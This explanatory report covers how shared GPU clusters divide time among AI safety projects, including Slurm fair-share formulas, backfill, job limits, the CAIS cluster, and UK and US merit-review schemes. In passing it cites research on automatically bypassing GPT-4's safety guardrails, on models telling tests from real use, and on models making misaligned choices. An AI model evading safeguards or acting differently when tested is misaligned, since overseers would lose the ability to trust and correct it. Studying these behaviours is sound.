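# Allocating GPU Time Among Safety Research Projects on Shared Clusters

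## How a shared GPU cluster works and why safety projects compete for it

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip on which researchers train and run most AI models. A GPU cluster is a set of these chips, linked by a fast network, that many people share. Universities, national computing centres and a few non-profits run such clusters. AI safety researchers study how AI systems come to deceive people or cause harm and how to prevent it. Those who work outside the large AI companies often depend on shared clusters. Demand usually exceeds supply, so the people who run a cluster need rules for dividing its time, which they mostly count in GPU-hours (one GPU assigned to a project for one hour).

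There are four main views on how to allocate GPU time. Some operators favour an open queue that gives lower priority to groups that have recently used a lot. Others want experts to judge written proposals. A third group wants to reserve blocks of GPUs for large training runs, and a fourth focuses on lending out idle GPUs. Many clusters mix these approaches. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from general university and company clusters, and very little comes from clusters that serve only safety research. The best-known safety-only cluster belongs to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that lends its GPUs to safety researchers for free.

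### One job, from submission to completion

A cluster is made up of servers called nodes, which often hold four or eight GPUs each. A researcher with an account first connects to a login node. *Getting Started*, a page of the CAIS cluster's user guide, warns that many people share the login nodes and that nobody should run heavy computation there. The researcher instead writes a short script that describes the work and requests GPUs and time, then submits it as a job. The sample script in CAIS's *GPU jobs* requests one node, one GPU, two processor cores and ten minutes.

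The script goes to the scheduler, the software that decides which waiting job starts next and where. CAIS uses Slurm, a common open-source scheduler. According to the *Overview* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, it gives users access to nodes for a period, starts and monitors the work there, and manages the queue when waiting jobs need more resources than are free.

A study of AI audits provides a real example of cluster jobs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked what an outside auditor needs to check an AI model. For one part of the study, they trained small neural networks to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. They submitted 1,920 tasks through Slurm and requested one GPU, four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and up to 24 hours for each.

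A job like this starts as PENDING in Slurm, which SchedMD's *Job State Codes* defines as queued and waiting to start. It moves to RUNNING once enough GPUs are free and it has sufficient priority. CAIS's *What is Slurm?* explains that priority on the CAIS cluster depends on the job's size, how long it has waited and its group's past use. On many clusters, a running job has exclusive use of its GPUs, however little it uses them.

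The 24 hours in the request are the job's walltime, the running time a user asks for. If the job reaches that limit, the scheduler stops it and marks it TIMEOUT. The job may then lose its work, so users have good reason to ask for more time than they expect to need. In the audit study, the median task finished in 15.7 minutes and the longest took 339 minutes, less than a quarter of the limit. A scheduler that relies on the requested times has to allow for each of those GPUs staying busy for a full day.

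Jobs also fail. Ninety-seven of the audit tasks crashed at start-up because they landed on a node with a faulty GPU, and Goyal and colleagues ran them again. Two of the repeats then hit a second fault. Their program saved a checkpoint, a record of its results, after each stage, so a repeat could resume from the last completed stage. Checkpointing takes little effort in a 15-minute task, but in a two-week training run it determines how much work a hardware fault destroys. It also limits the loss when the scheduler preempts a job, which means stopping it to give its GPUs to a job with a stronger claim. On the CAIS cluster, a checkpoint would sit on a filesystem that every compute node can reach, so a job can resume on a different node. According to CAIS's *Storage*, each user gets 500 GB there, which limits how many checkpoints of a large model one person can keep.

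A cluster's operator can measure both occupancy and utilisation, which people often confuse. Occupancy is the share of available GPU-hours assigned to jobs, whether or not the GPUs are working. Utilisation is the share of a GPU's capacity that is doing computation. All of a cluster's GPUs can be assigned to jobs while most of their capacity is idle. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi, the usual monitoring tool, adds to the confusion. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), a study of a research cluster at Princeton, points out that the tool reports how much of the time a GPU is running anything. A program that keeps only one of the 108 processing units on an NVIDIA A100 busy can therefore register as 100 per cent. CAIS recommends nvidia-smi to its users for checking whether their jobs run efficiently.

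### Who gets in, how much they get and whose job runs next

Before the audit tasks could join a queue, somebody had to approve their authors to use the cluster. Admission determines who may submit jobs. On the CAIS cluster, a principal investigator, usually the professor who leads a research group, writes to an administrator, and approved users receive a username. Allocation determines how many GPU-hours each project may use over a month or a year, though some clusters set no such limit. Queue order determines which waiting job starts when GPUs become free. People usually make admission and allocation decisions every few weeks or months, while the scheduler manages the queue automatically and continuously.

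People debating fairness on clusters often confuse how much GPU time a project is allocated with when its jobs run, and a remedy aimed at the wrong one does nothing. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 GPUs whose operators had divided it among twelve groups with fixed monthly quotas. Users submitted jobs in bursts during the day, reached their group's quota and then waited while GPUs elsewhere in the cluster sat unused. Average compute utilisation over the week of measurement was 19.8 per cent. Reordering the queue would not have started a job blocked by its group's quota. A project can also have a generous allocation and still miss its deadline because its jobs start too late.

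Admission is the hardest of the three to study because job records omit researchers whom the operator turned away or who never applied. The records show how long admitted researchers waited, but a cluster can keep its queue short by admitting few people.

### The CAIS cluster

CAIS says it runs its cluster because useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive and awkward to run, so many researchers outside industry cannot do this work. Research the cluster has supported includes an automatic method for getting past GPT-4's safety guardrails and a simple lie detector for language models.

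The published size of the CAIS cluster varies. The undated application form describes 256 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and a fast connection between nodes, which training runs spread over many servers need. CAIS wrote on the form that, because capacity was limited, the application was "primarily for professors", though others could apply. The form also has a notice that applications are closed. In November 2026 the cluster's web page listed 80 A100s and more than 150 active researchers, and CAIS was not accepting new applications for external access. Another version of that page, also undated, lists 256 GPUs and limits new outside access to users who hold a grant for AI safety research from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

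In the November figures, the cluster has 80 GPUs and 150 researchers. Running without a break, the GPUs supply 26,880 GPU-hours in 14 days. Divided equally, that is about 179 GPU-hours per researcher, or a little more than half a GPU each. Few researchers need GPUs every day of every fortnight, so the active ones can have more than this. Still, the closed door and the small average share both indicate that even a cluster that serves only safety research has to ration GPU time.

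### Few alternatives outside the cluster

Researchers who cannot get onto such a cluster often have few alternatives. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), gathered answers in April 2024 from 50 researchers at 35 institutions, recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. The sample is small and self-selected, and the answers are more than two years old. The survey also covers academic AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety researchers.

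The survey details are consistent with crowded clusters. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer around deadlines, when everyone in a field wants to run final experiments. Four in ten had no way to run one job across several nodes at their institution, which rules out the largest runs there even when GPUs are free.

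For most research groups, renting GPUs is a poor alternative to sharing a cluster. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, against roughly $650,000 to reserve the equivalent from Amazon's cloud service for five years. A project that needs GPUs for only a few days can still rent them cheaply, as several of the small safety studies described below did.

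### Small projects and large ones

Safety research on existing models tends to need little GPU time. Evaluations put test questions to a model and score the answers. Probing reads the numbers inside a model while it works, to find out what the model represents. Light fine-tuning briefly continues a finished model's training on new examples. A typical project is *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looked inside a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for signs that it can tell a test from real use. All the experiments took about 40 GPU-hours. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tested claims about the roles of individual components in language models, needed 60 to 80 GPU-hours. For fine-tuning, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026)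 lists runs from about one GPU-hour for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 22 for one with 7 billion.

Published figures can understate how much computing a small project needed. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models notice when researchers insert a concept into their internal workings, used about 600 GPU-hours. Only about a fifth of that went to the experiments in the final paper. The rest went to preliminary tests, design changes and runs left out of the paper. An applicant who budgeted only for the final experiments would have run out of GPU time early.

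A project made up of small jobs can also use a lot of GPU time. The 1,920 audit tasks used 1,287.5 GPU-hours in total, although half of them finished within 16 minutes. For another part of the study, Goyal and colleagues ran 1,280 tasks on four GPUs each, which took 1,929.8 GPU-hours, plus 448.5 more for failed, cancelled or superseded attempts. A rule that favours small jobs would have favoured this project throughout, despite its large total use.

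The large projects mostly train models from scratch to learn how something in the training data shapes a model's later behaviour. The clean test is to train several models that differ only in that part of the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. Adding about one per cent of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate of misaligned choices on one set of test questions from 45 to 9 per cent. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, a newer chip than the A100, at the Isambard supercomputing facility in Bristol. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points, the usual check that a result is not a fluke.

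This would be impractical for a researcher with four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues timed training steps and estimated that Pythia-6.9B, an open language model of the same size, would take 170 days to train on four A100s and 77 days on eight.

Training from scratch does not always take so much GPU time. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained 21 image-generating models to see how unsafe pictures in the training data affect what a model produces, using about 2,581 GPU-hours in total, or about 123 per model. Design choices also affect GPU time. Tice and colleagues found that adding the synthetic documents only in roughly the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a follow-up study could start from an existing checkpoint and skip most of the training.

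Nobody appears to have counted safety projects by size. For AI research as a whole, participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation expected few researchers to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks and many to need four to eight (*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024). This is a judgement, but it matches the uses that survey respondents reported.

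### An imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs

A cluster of ten nodes with eight identical GPUs each can illustrate the conflict between the two sizes. Without breakdowns or maintenance, it supplies 80 × 24 × 14 = 26,880 GPU-hours in 14 days. It has as many GPUs as CAIS listed in November 2026, but its users and projects are invented.

One team asks for 64 GPUs for the whole 14 days to train a language model from scratch. That comes to 64 × 24 × 14 = 21,504 GPU-hours, close to the amount used to train one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*. The other applicants have small projects of 200 GPU-hours each, enough for a modest probing or fine-tuning study and a few failed runs. The large run uses about as much GPU time as 107 of these small projects.

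| Use of the 14 days | Large runs | Small projects (200 GPU-hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects only | 0 | about 134 |
| Large run on eight nodes, small projects on the other two | 1 | about 27 |

A comparison between two models trained from scratch would need the eight nodes for a second fortnight as well.

Projects also differ in how many GPUs they need at once. A small project can use one GPU for a little over eight days, or eight GPUs for 25 hours, and can split its work to fit whichever GPUs are free. The large run needs eight complete nodes at once. If three small jobs each use one GPU on a different node, the large run cannot start, even though 77 of the 80 GPUs are free.

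## The case for an open queue with fair shares

Supporters of an open queue would use scheduling software to settle a conflict like this one. The operator admits many research groups without asking for proposals and sets rules for how the scheduler divides the GPUs among groups with work waiting. On the CAIS cluster, an approved user can open a session on a free GPU with a single command.

Supporters of an open queue argue mainly that nobody can reliably tell in advance which experiments will work. A researcher may need ten GPU-hours to check whether a probe works on a new model. Writing a proposal and waiting for a committee to read it could easily take longer than the experiment. Ordinary projects also include a lot of exploratory work. In *Latent Introspection*, it took about four-fifths of the GPU time, and the researchers could hardly have listed it in an application.

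Some operators of general research clusters also object to ranking research. TU Delft's *Slurm questions*, a help page for a cluster at the Dutch university, tells users that "no type of research can make special claims regarding resources", because everyone on the cluster depends on it equally. The argument is weaker for a safety cluster, which has a narrower purpose. Its operator may well think some projects matter more than others, and in that case an open queue makes sense only if the operator doubts that anyone can tell which ones.

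The other attraction is quick starts. *Compute job scheduling*, from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, lists a primary goal of keeping enough capacity idle that groups with no jobs running can start work quickly.

### First come, first served

The simplest open queue starts jobs in the order they arrive. Slurm offers this as a setting, although SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* recommends a more elaborate rule in most cases.

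A first-come queue gives an advantage to whoever submits early and in bulk, even if they do nothing wrong. Suppose Goyal and colleagues had submitted all 1,920 tasks from their audit study at once to the imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs. At their actual running times, the tasks would fill every GPU for about 16 hours, and a second group that submitted a ten-minute test a moment later would wait for nearly all of that time. If every task had run for the 24 hours requested, the wait would have been 24 days.

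Asking users to be considerate does not always prevent this. Aalborg University in Denmark preferred not to cap each student's use of its cluster and asked users to keep an eye on the queue. According to the university's *Fair usage*, several users then occupied a disproportionate share, and the university limited each user to eight running jobs and eight GPUs.

### The priority sum

Slurm's usual alternative is to give each waiting job a score and put the highest first. Leaving out some minor terms, the score is:

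priority = (age weight × age) + (share weight × fair share) + (size weight × size) + (class weight × service class)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses its weight. The age factor rises as a job waits and by default reaches 1 after seven days. The size factor by default rises with the number of nodes or processors requested, though an operator can reverse this. A service class, which Slurm calls a quality of service, is a label such as "short" or "interactive" with its own limits and priority value. The fair-share factor falls as a group's recent use rises above its assigned share.

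The weights differ widely between clusters. Empire AI Alpha is an academic AI cluster of 192 GPUs that ten institutions share. Arias describes its rule as "Equity First" in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*. The other clusters in the table serve many kinds of research and are at North Carolina State University, Harvard Medical School, TU Delft, and HPC2N, a computing centre in Umeå, Sweden. NC State's *How Job Priority Works* and TU Delft's *Priorities, Partitions, Quality of Service & Reservations* list the settings for those two universities' clusters.

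| Cluster | Fair share | Waiting time | Job size | Service class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | none given |
| NC State | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Harvard Medical School | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| TU Delft | 20,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000,000 |
| HPC2N | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. On Empire AI Alpha, the maximum credit for waiting is worth as much as a difference of 0.2 in the fair-share factor. At HPC2N, a job gains no priority by waiting, so a group that has used a lot moves up only as its past use counts for less. NC State's large service-class weight adds nothing to jobs in most of the classes open to everyone, because those classes have a priority value of zero. Fair share therefore decides between jobs of the same class, and the top class is reserved for groups that bought hardware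 for the cluster.

These figures record what operators have chosen, which is different from evidence that the choices shorten anyone's wait.

### How past use lowers a group's priority

To compute fair share, Slurm first adds up each group's past use, discounting older use. With the default half-life of seven days, a GPU-hour used a week ago counts as half, and one used two weeks ago as a quarter. Operators set very different half-lives. TU Delft uses two days, Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* gives 14 days for a Finnish university cluster, and the University of Surrey's *Job priority and "Fairshare"* gives 30. SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025) points out that with a half-life of one day, 96.9 per cent of a group's past use disappears in five days.

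The classic formula then turns use into a score. A copy of Slurm's documentation kept by Debian, a project that distributes the Linux operating system, gives it in a form that amounts, for top-level groups, to:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is the group's fraction of everyone's recent use, after the discount, and S is its assigned fraction of the cluster. If ten groups have equal shares, S is 0.1 for each. A group with 0.3 of recent use has U/S = 3 and a score of 2^(−3) = 0.125. A group with 0.05 has U/S = 0.5 and scores 0.71. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used nothing scores 1.

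With Empire AI Alpha's weights, the light group's new job would get about 35,400 points for fair share. The heavy group's job would get 6,250, or 16,250 with the full waiting credit of 10,000. The second group in the audit example would therefore go to the front of the queue as soon as the first group's use had registered. Because the audit tasks were so short, a GPU would come free about every 30 seconds on average, and the test could start almost at once.

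Fair share has no effect on jobs that are already running. If one person fills an empty cluster with five-day jobs on a Friday evening, everyone else may have to wait until Wednesday, whatever their fair-share scores. Aalto Scientific Computing regards this as fair, though annoying, because nobody else was waiting when the jobs started. One remedy it describes is to limit the total GPU-hours of each user's running jobs, counting each job as its number of GPUs multiplied by its length. A limit of 120 GPU-hours would allow one five-day job or 30 four-hour jobs on a single GPU each, so a user could fill the cluster with short jobs but not with long ones.

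Groups that have used more than their share get a low score, but SchedMD explains that their jobs still run when the machine would otherwise sit idle. Fair share differs in this respect from the fixed monthly quotas in *DeepShare*.

### Equal shares for unequal groups

One objection to equal shares is that they don't account for a lab's size or the value of its research. A lab of twenty people gets the same S as a lab of two, and a routine repeat of a known result has the same claim on the GPUs as a test of a promising new safeguard. Harvard Medical School instead gives each user the same number of shares, which treats people equally but can let a lab increase its total by registering more students.

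Operators can also assign unequal shares. If one group in the example had S = 0.3, its use of 0.3 would give a score of 0.5 instead of 0.125. TU Delft sets shares by how much hardware each group contributed. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, bases each project's share on its awarded computing time, according to its *Slurm Fairshare Refresher*.

Unequal shares can account for differences in merit, but somebody has to decide who deserves more, and much of the appeal of an open queue is that it avoids that decision. In practice, some judgement usually happens earlier, at admission. For example, under the Schmidt Sciences rule on CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page, a funder has already selected anyone who joins the queue from outside. An open queue among selected groups is easier to defend than one that anybody can enter, because the remaining differences in merit are probably smaller.

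### Fair Tree

Since version 19.05, Slurm's default has been a different method, Fair Tree, described in SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*. The scheduler first divides each group's share by its use (S/U), so the group at 0.05 in the example gets 2 and the group at 0.3 gets 0.33. It sorts the groups by this number, then sorts the users within each group the same way, to produce a single ranking of all users. A user's fair-share factor is their rank, counted from the bottom, divided by the number of users.

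With ten groups of five users and no ties, the users in the top group score 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, and those in the bottom group score from 0.10 down to 0.02. Every member of a group with light usage therefore ranks above every member of a group with heavy usage. NC State warns its users that one busy project can lower the standing of a whole department.

Because Fair Tree ranks groups, it discards how far apart they are. Under the classic formula, two groups at 0.099 and 0.101 of recent use have almost identical scores, so waiting time would decide between their jobs. Under Fair Tree, all five users of the first group rank above all five of the second. The effect is strongest with few groups. Kadlof (2022), in *Understanding fairshare factor*, asked other Slurm administrators why one account's factor swung between extremes. One explained that the factor was 0.9 while the account's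 discounted use was below that of the only other account, and fell to 0.2 once it had used more.

Ranking also gives the bottom group the same score whether it has used twice its share or six times. A safety cluster with only a few groups might prefer the classic formula because it distinguishes a slightly heavy user from one that took most of the machine.

### Filling the gaps with backfill

Scheduling by priority alone would waste a lot of GPU time. Suppose the 64-GPU job is at the front of the queue on the imaginary cluster and six of the ten nodes are free. Two more will be free in 12 hours, and the last two will be busy all week. If the scheduler started nothing else while the job waited, 48 GPUs would sit idle for 12 hours, a loss of 576 GPU-hours.

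Backfill lets the scheduler start lower-priority jobs in such a gap if they will not delay the job at the front of the queue. An eight-GPU job with a walltime of ten hours can start, but an audit task that requested 24 hours cannot, no matter how soon it would actually finish.

This gives users a reason to request less time, which fair share does not do, because Slurm counts the time a group's jobs use rather than the time they request. NC State tells its users that a job that requests four days but runs for two hours misses chances to start early.

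### Splitting and padding jobs

Users can try to exploit any published rule. Splitting a project into many small jobs does not reduce the group's charge, because Slurm adds up the total. Small jobs do fit into gaps more easily, which benefits everyone as long as the number of jobs stays manageable. Empire AI Alpha allows each researcher 30 running jobs and 200 in the system in total, so the 1,920 audit tasks would have to be submitted in ten batches. Arias adds that the limits also protect researchers, since a user who ran too many jobs at once could ruin their own score in a day. NC State counts an array, which is a set of similar jobs submitted together, as one job against its limits, so a study like the audit could be submitted all at once.

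Slurm's default settings create a more serious loophole because they measure use in processor time, not GPU time. Someone could request a GPU with very few processor cores and look like a light user. Empire AI Alpha closes it by counting each GPU as 12 processor cores.

Users can also trade future priority for better service. Under UChicago DSI's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, which covers the University of Chicago's data science cluster, an hour in the ordinary class counts once against a user's fair share. An hour in a class that guarantees an uninterrupted run counts four times, and an hour of interactive work, which starts soonest, counts eight times. Anyone can use these two classes, but frequent use lowers a user's priority in the queue.

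### The CAIS settings and the 64-GPU project

CAIS combines job size, waiting time and fair share to set a job's priority. CAIS's *Running jobs* advises users to request the fewest GPUs that will run a job efficiently, because requesting more lowers their group's priority faster and lengthens its later waits. It gives no weights or half-life and does not specify whether a larger job gains or loses points for its size.

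Suppose the team that wants 64 GPUs for 14 days is one of ten groups with equal shares, the cluster is always full, and the team has used nothing recently. Its fair-share factor is 1, so its first job goes to the front of the queue or close to it and waits mainly for eight nodes to empty. The team then has 80 per cent of the GPUs for two weeks. With a half-life of seven days, its share of recent use reaches 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−14/7)) = 0.6, and its fair-share factor falls to 2^(−6), or about 0.016. If the study compares two models trained from scratch, the job for the second model joins the queue with that low priority.

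The half-life determines how long the penalty lasts.

| Half-life | Team's share of recent use after the run | Fair-share score | Idle days until use falls to the assigned 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.79 | 0.004 | 6 |
| 7 days | 0.60 | 0.016 | 18 |
| 30 days | 0.22 | 0.22 | 34 |

With a short half-life, a large run sharply lowers the team's priority, which recovers within a week. A long half-life barely lowers it after a single run, but the effect lasts a month. The short half-life seems better for occasional large runs, though a group that takes most of the cluster every other week would regain its priority just as quickly.

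A job-size weight can offset part of the penalty. With a seven-day half-life and Empire AI Alpha's weights, the second job would start with about 780 points for fair share and 4,000 for size, against roughly 36,700 for a new job from one of the other nine groups. The second job would overtake new jobs after about 11 days, as the team's past use counted for less and the job gained points for waiting. This would take about 13 days with no size weight and about five with a size weight of 25,000. All three estimates are optimistic because a real queue also contains jobs that have already been waiting.

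*Job Priorities on Kestrel*, written for the same national laboratory's supercomputer when the laboratory was called NREL, explains that favouring large jobs helps them collect the nodes they need faster. This disadvantages groups that have used less than their share and still see a large job pass them. Giving job size a heavy weight also encourages users to request GPUs they do not need, which CAIS asks its users to avoid.

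Few open queues would accept a 14-day job. The limit is three or five days at Aalto, seven at TU Delft, and 12 hours in the general section of the Chicago cluster. The team would have to save a checkpoint at each limit and queue again. With a seven-day limit and a seven-day half-life, the team's share of recent use at the halfway point would be 0.4 and its score 0.06, so the model could sit half-trained for days while other groups' jobs ran. Supporters of reserved blocks start their argument from this problem, which is the weakest point in the case for an open queue.

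### Service classes at TU Delft

TU Delft sorts jobs into classes by length to keep starts quick. Its published classes are from a system that the university was replacing. According to TU Delft's *News* (2026), the last hardware was due to move to a new environment in early November 2026. The main classes on the older system were as follows.

| Class | Longest run | Priority value | GPUs for all users together | GPUs per user |
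|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 1 hour | 100 | no limit given | 2 |
| Short | 4 hours | 50 | 109 | 64 |
| Medium | 36 hours | 35 | 103 | 45 |
| Long | 7 days | 25 | 96 | 25 |

The percentages given with these limits imply a total of about 128 GPUs. Long jobs could occupy at most three-quarters of them, so some were always left for shorter jobs. Short jobs also had higher priority. With TU Delft's weights, the gap between the short and long classes affected priority as much as a difference of 0.5 in the fair-share factor. The reasoning is that long jobs occupy GPUs for days, while short ones fit into gaps and soon free the GPUs for other users.

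The users themselves set these limits. TU Delft's *Policies & Usage Guidelines*, written for the new environment, keeps a user board that meets every quarter and decides the policies. Researchers still argue over how to divide the cluster, but about general rules rather than the merit of each other's projects.

The classes suit small safety projects well, because a researcher can test a script interactively and then run a probing or fine-tuning study as short jobs. They are almost unworkable for the 64-GPU team. One user could get 64 GPUs only in the short class, so a 14-day run would need 84 consecutive four-hour jobs, each with its own wait in the queue.

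Simple caps slow large projects even more. Stanford's *HAI Compute Cluster* page gives an example quota of eight GPUs per user and 16 per team outside its low-priority queue. The team's run would take 56 days on 16 GPUs and 112 days under Aalborg's cap of eight. Caps also bring back some of the waste that fair share was meant to prevent. Aalto Scientific Computing reports that some users complain about idle GPUs that a per-user limit stops them from using, while others complain that every GPU is taken and they cannot start quickly.

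## The case for reviewing proposals on merit

Under an open queue, a team that wants 64 GPUs for 14 days gets whatever the fair-share formula and the caps allow, regardless of how good its experiment is. Under merit review, experts read the team's proposal alongside the others and decide whether it deserves the time more than the hundred or so small projects that could use it instead.

The main argument for merit review is scarcity. In Canada's 2025 competition for time on its national clusters, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada could award only 31 per cent of the GPU time that applicants requested. Supporters of merit review want the projects with the weakest justification to be the ones that go without, and they don't think a formula based on past use can identify them.

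Review also suits experiments that are worth little unless they finish. A comparison between two models trained from scratch shows almost nothing until the second is trained, so it makes sense to decide before starting whether the study deserves enough time for both. Fair-share scheduling can't guarantee that time, because the team's priority drops sharply halfway through.

### The UK's ladder of awards

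The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a government programme that gives researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers. Its main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, handles the applications. AIRR serves AI research of all kinds, so lessons from it may not fully apply to a cluster that serves only safety projects.

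UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, where newcomers start. A member of staff reads each application, UKRI makes awards every fortnight, and successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. People who have never used AIRR have priority. A project that has used more than 90 per cent of its award can ask once for an extra 50 per cent.

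UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes the next step up, which was the Innovator route. UKRI has also run two calls with budgets of 8 million GPU-hours each: *AI for Science* (described in its *AIRR compute opportunity*) and the *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. An independent panel of AI researchers reviewed applications to a separate call for large projects, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*.

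| Route | GPU-hours per project | Total budget (GPU-hours) | Time to use them | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | varies each fortnight | 3 months | programme staff |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 2 million | 6 months | other applicants |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 8 million | 6 months | two appointed panellists |
| AI open access (2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 8 million | 6 or 12 months | other applicants |

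UKRI expected teams seeking an Innovator award to have already used a smaller award. For those that had not, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the rest of the time until they had shown that their work was feasible at that scale. In the 2026 call, reviewers scored proposals partly on previous use of GPUs.

Asking for proof of earlier GPU use answers part of the objection that nobody can predict which experiments will work. A team that has used 10,000 GPU-hours knows how much GPU time a training run takes and whether its program still works across many nodes, so reviewers can judge measurements instead of guesses. UKRI's example of proof, that the project had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, is less convincing because a team with an inefficient program would reach that total sooner.

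The award sizes also leave a gap for some safety projects. The small studies described earlier would fit easily into a Gateway award, and so would the whole audit study by Goyal and colleagues, which used fewer than 4,000 GPU-hours. One model from *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000, which is more than a Gateway award provides even with the extra half. Comparing two such models would take 40,000, but the other routes have a minimum of 50,000, so the team would have to add a third model. That could be worthwhile if the third model were the repeat run that Tice and colleagues didn't have the compute for, but it could also be added only to meet the minimum.

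### How applicants review each other

On the Innovator route and in the 2026 call, applicants judged each other's proposals, which UKRI calls distributed peer review. Its practical advantages are that UKRI does not have to recruit outside reviewers and that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals.

Under the 2026 rules in *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, UKRI first checks that each proposal is eligible and within the scope of the call. It then sends every applicant up to five other proposals, which can ask for very different amounts of GPU time. The applicant has three to four weeks to rate each one from one to five stars and write comments, preferably of at least 250 words. The proposal's authors receive the comments unedited.

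UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of any reviewer who misses the deadline. It also rejects the proposals of reviewers who keep giving low scores without good reasons. Reviewers may not use AI tools to prepare their reviews, because the proposals are confidential, but Gateway applicants may use AI to help write their applications.

Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), the rulebook for the Innovator trial, addresses this by splitting applicants into two groups that review each other, each with its own share of the budget. A reviewer who gives one star to everything she reads harms some proposals in the other group and helps others there, but she gains nothing because her own proposal competes only within her group. UKRI also ensures that no two applicants from the same institution review each other.

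UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier receive GPU time first. If the budget cannot cover them all, UKRI chooses among them partly at random, a method called partial randomisation. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again with some random selection. Proposals in the bottom tier get nothing. Staff from UKRI and the government's science department make the final decision.

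Suppose one group has a budget of 4 million GPU-hours. If the top-tier proposals total 3 million, UKRI can fund them all. If the middle-tier proposals total another 3 million, UKRI can fund about a third of those hours by lottery. The call does not specify what happens if the draw picks a proposal for 1.4 million when only 1 million is left.

### What 8 million GPU-hours can fund

The size of each award matters as much as the method of choosing projects. The 2026 budget can fund five projects at the maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours each, with 1 million left over, or 160 projects at the minimum of 50,000. Each maximum award uses as many GPU-hours as 28 minimum awards.

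Splitting the budget tightens this limit. If UKRI gave two review groups 4 million each, each group could fund only two projects of the maximum size, for a total of four. Each group would have 1.2 million left for smaller projects.

An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours equals about 160 GPUs running all year, twice the number CAIS listed for its whole cluster in November 2026. It would train about 70 models of the kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. Few groups could get that much from a queue that gave every group an equal share. But because there are so few top awards, a single doubtful decision can misdirect more than a sixth of the budget.

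### Whether safety research qualifies

Reviewers score proposals against criteria they did not choose. The 2026 call had six priority areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". Safety was not among them, and fit with the priorities was part of the first criterion.

A safety team could still apply under the last of these areas, an open-ended one that covers new algorithms and software tools. A new training method that makes models more honest might qualify as an algorithm. A test of whether existing models deceive their users would be harder to present as scientific discovery, and a reviewer who works on fusion would have little reason to give it five stars.

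The Gateway route is more open to safety research. UKRI's example topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and explain their decisions, and methods for detecting bias. UKRI also asks how a project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. On paper, then, a safety researcher can get 10,000 GPU-hours without much difficulty but needs to fit a science agenda to get more. Large safety studies are still possible at Isambard, since Tice and colleagues trained their models there.

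The US equivalent, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers access to computing from government centres and companies. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in 2024. Its first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with projects in health care or the environment as a secondary priority. Examples of safety work included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, reducing their vulnerability to attack and assuring that they obey safety guarantees.

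That emphasis did not last. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists six focus areas for the pilot as of September 2025, one of which combines interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery. Safety researchers could still apply, but they no longer had a call aimed mainly at them. A cluster with a charter limited to safety would protect its users from this kind of change.

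### Short proposals and start-up awards

NAIRR asks for much less paperwork than a research grant. A full proposal is at most three pages. At least two reviewers read it in a roughly monthly round, and a committee then matches successful projects to particular machines, sometimes changing the amount. Applicants hear within three months and need another one to three weeks for setup. Teams that only want to test their code can apply for a start-up award with an online form and an optional page of text, and they get a decision within two weeks.

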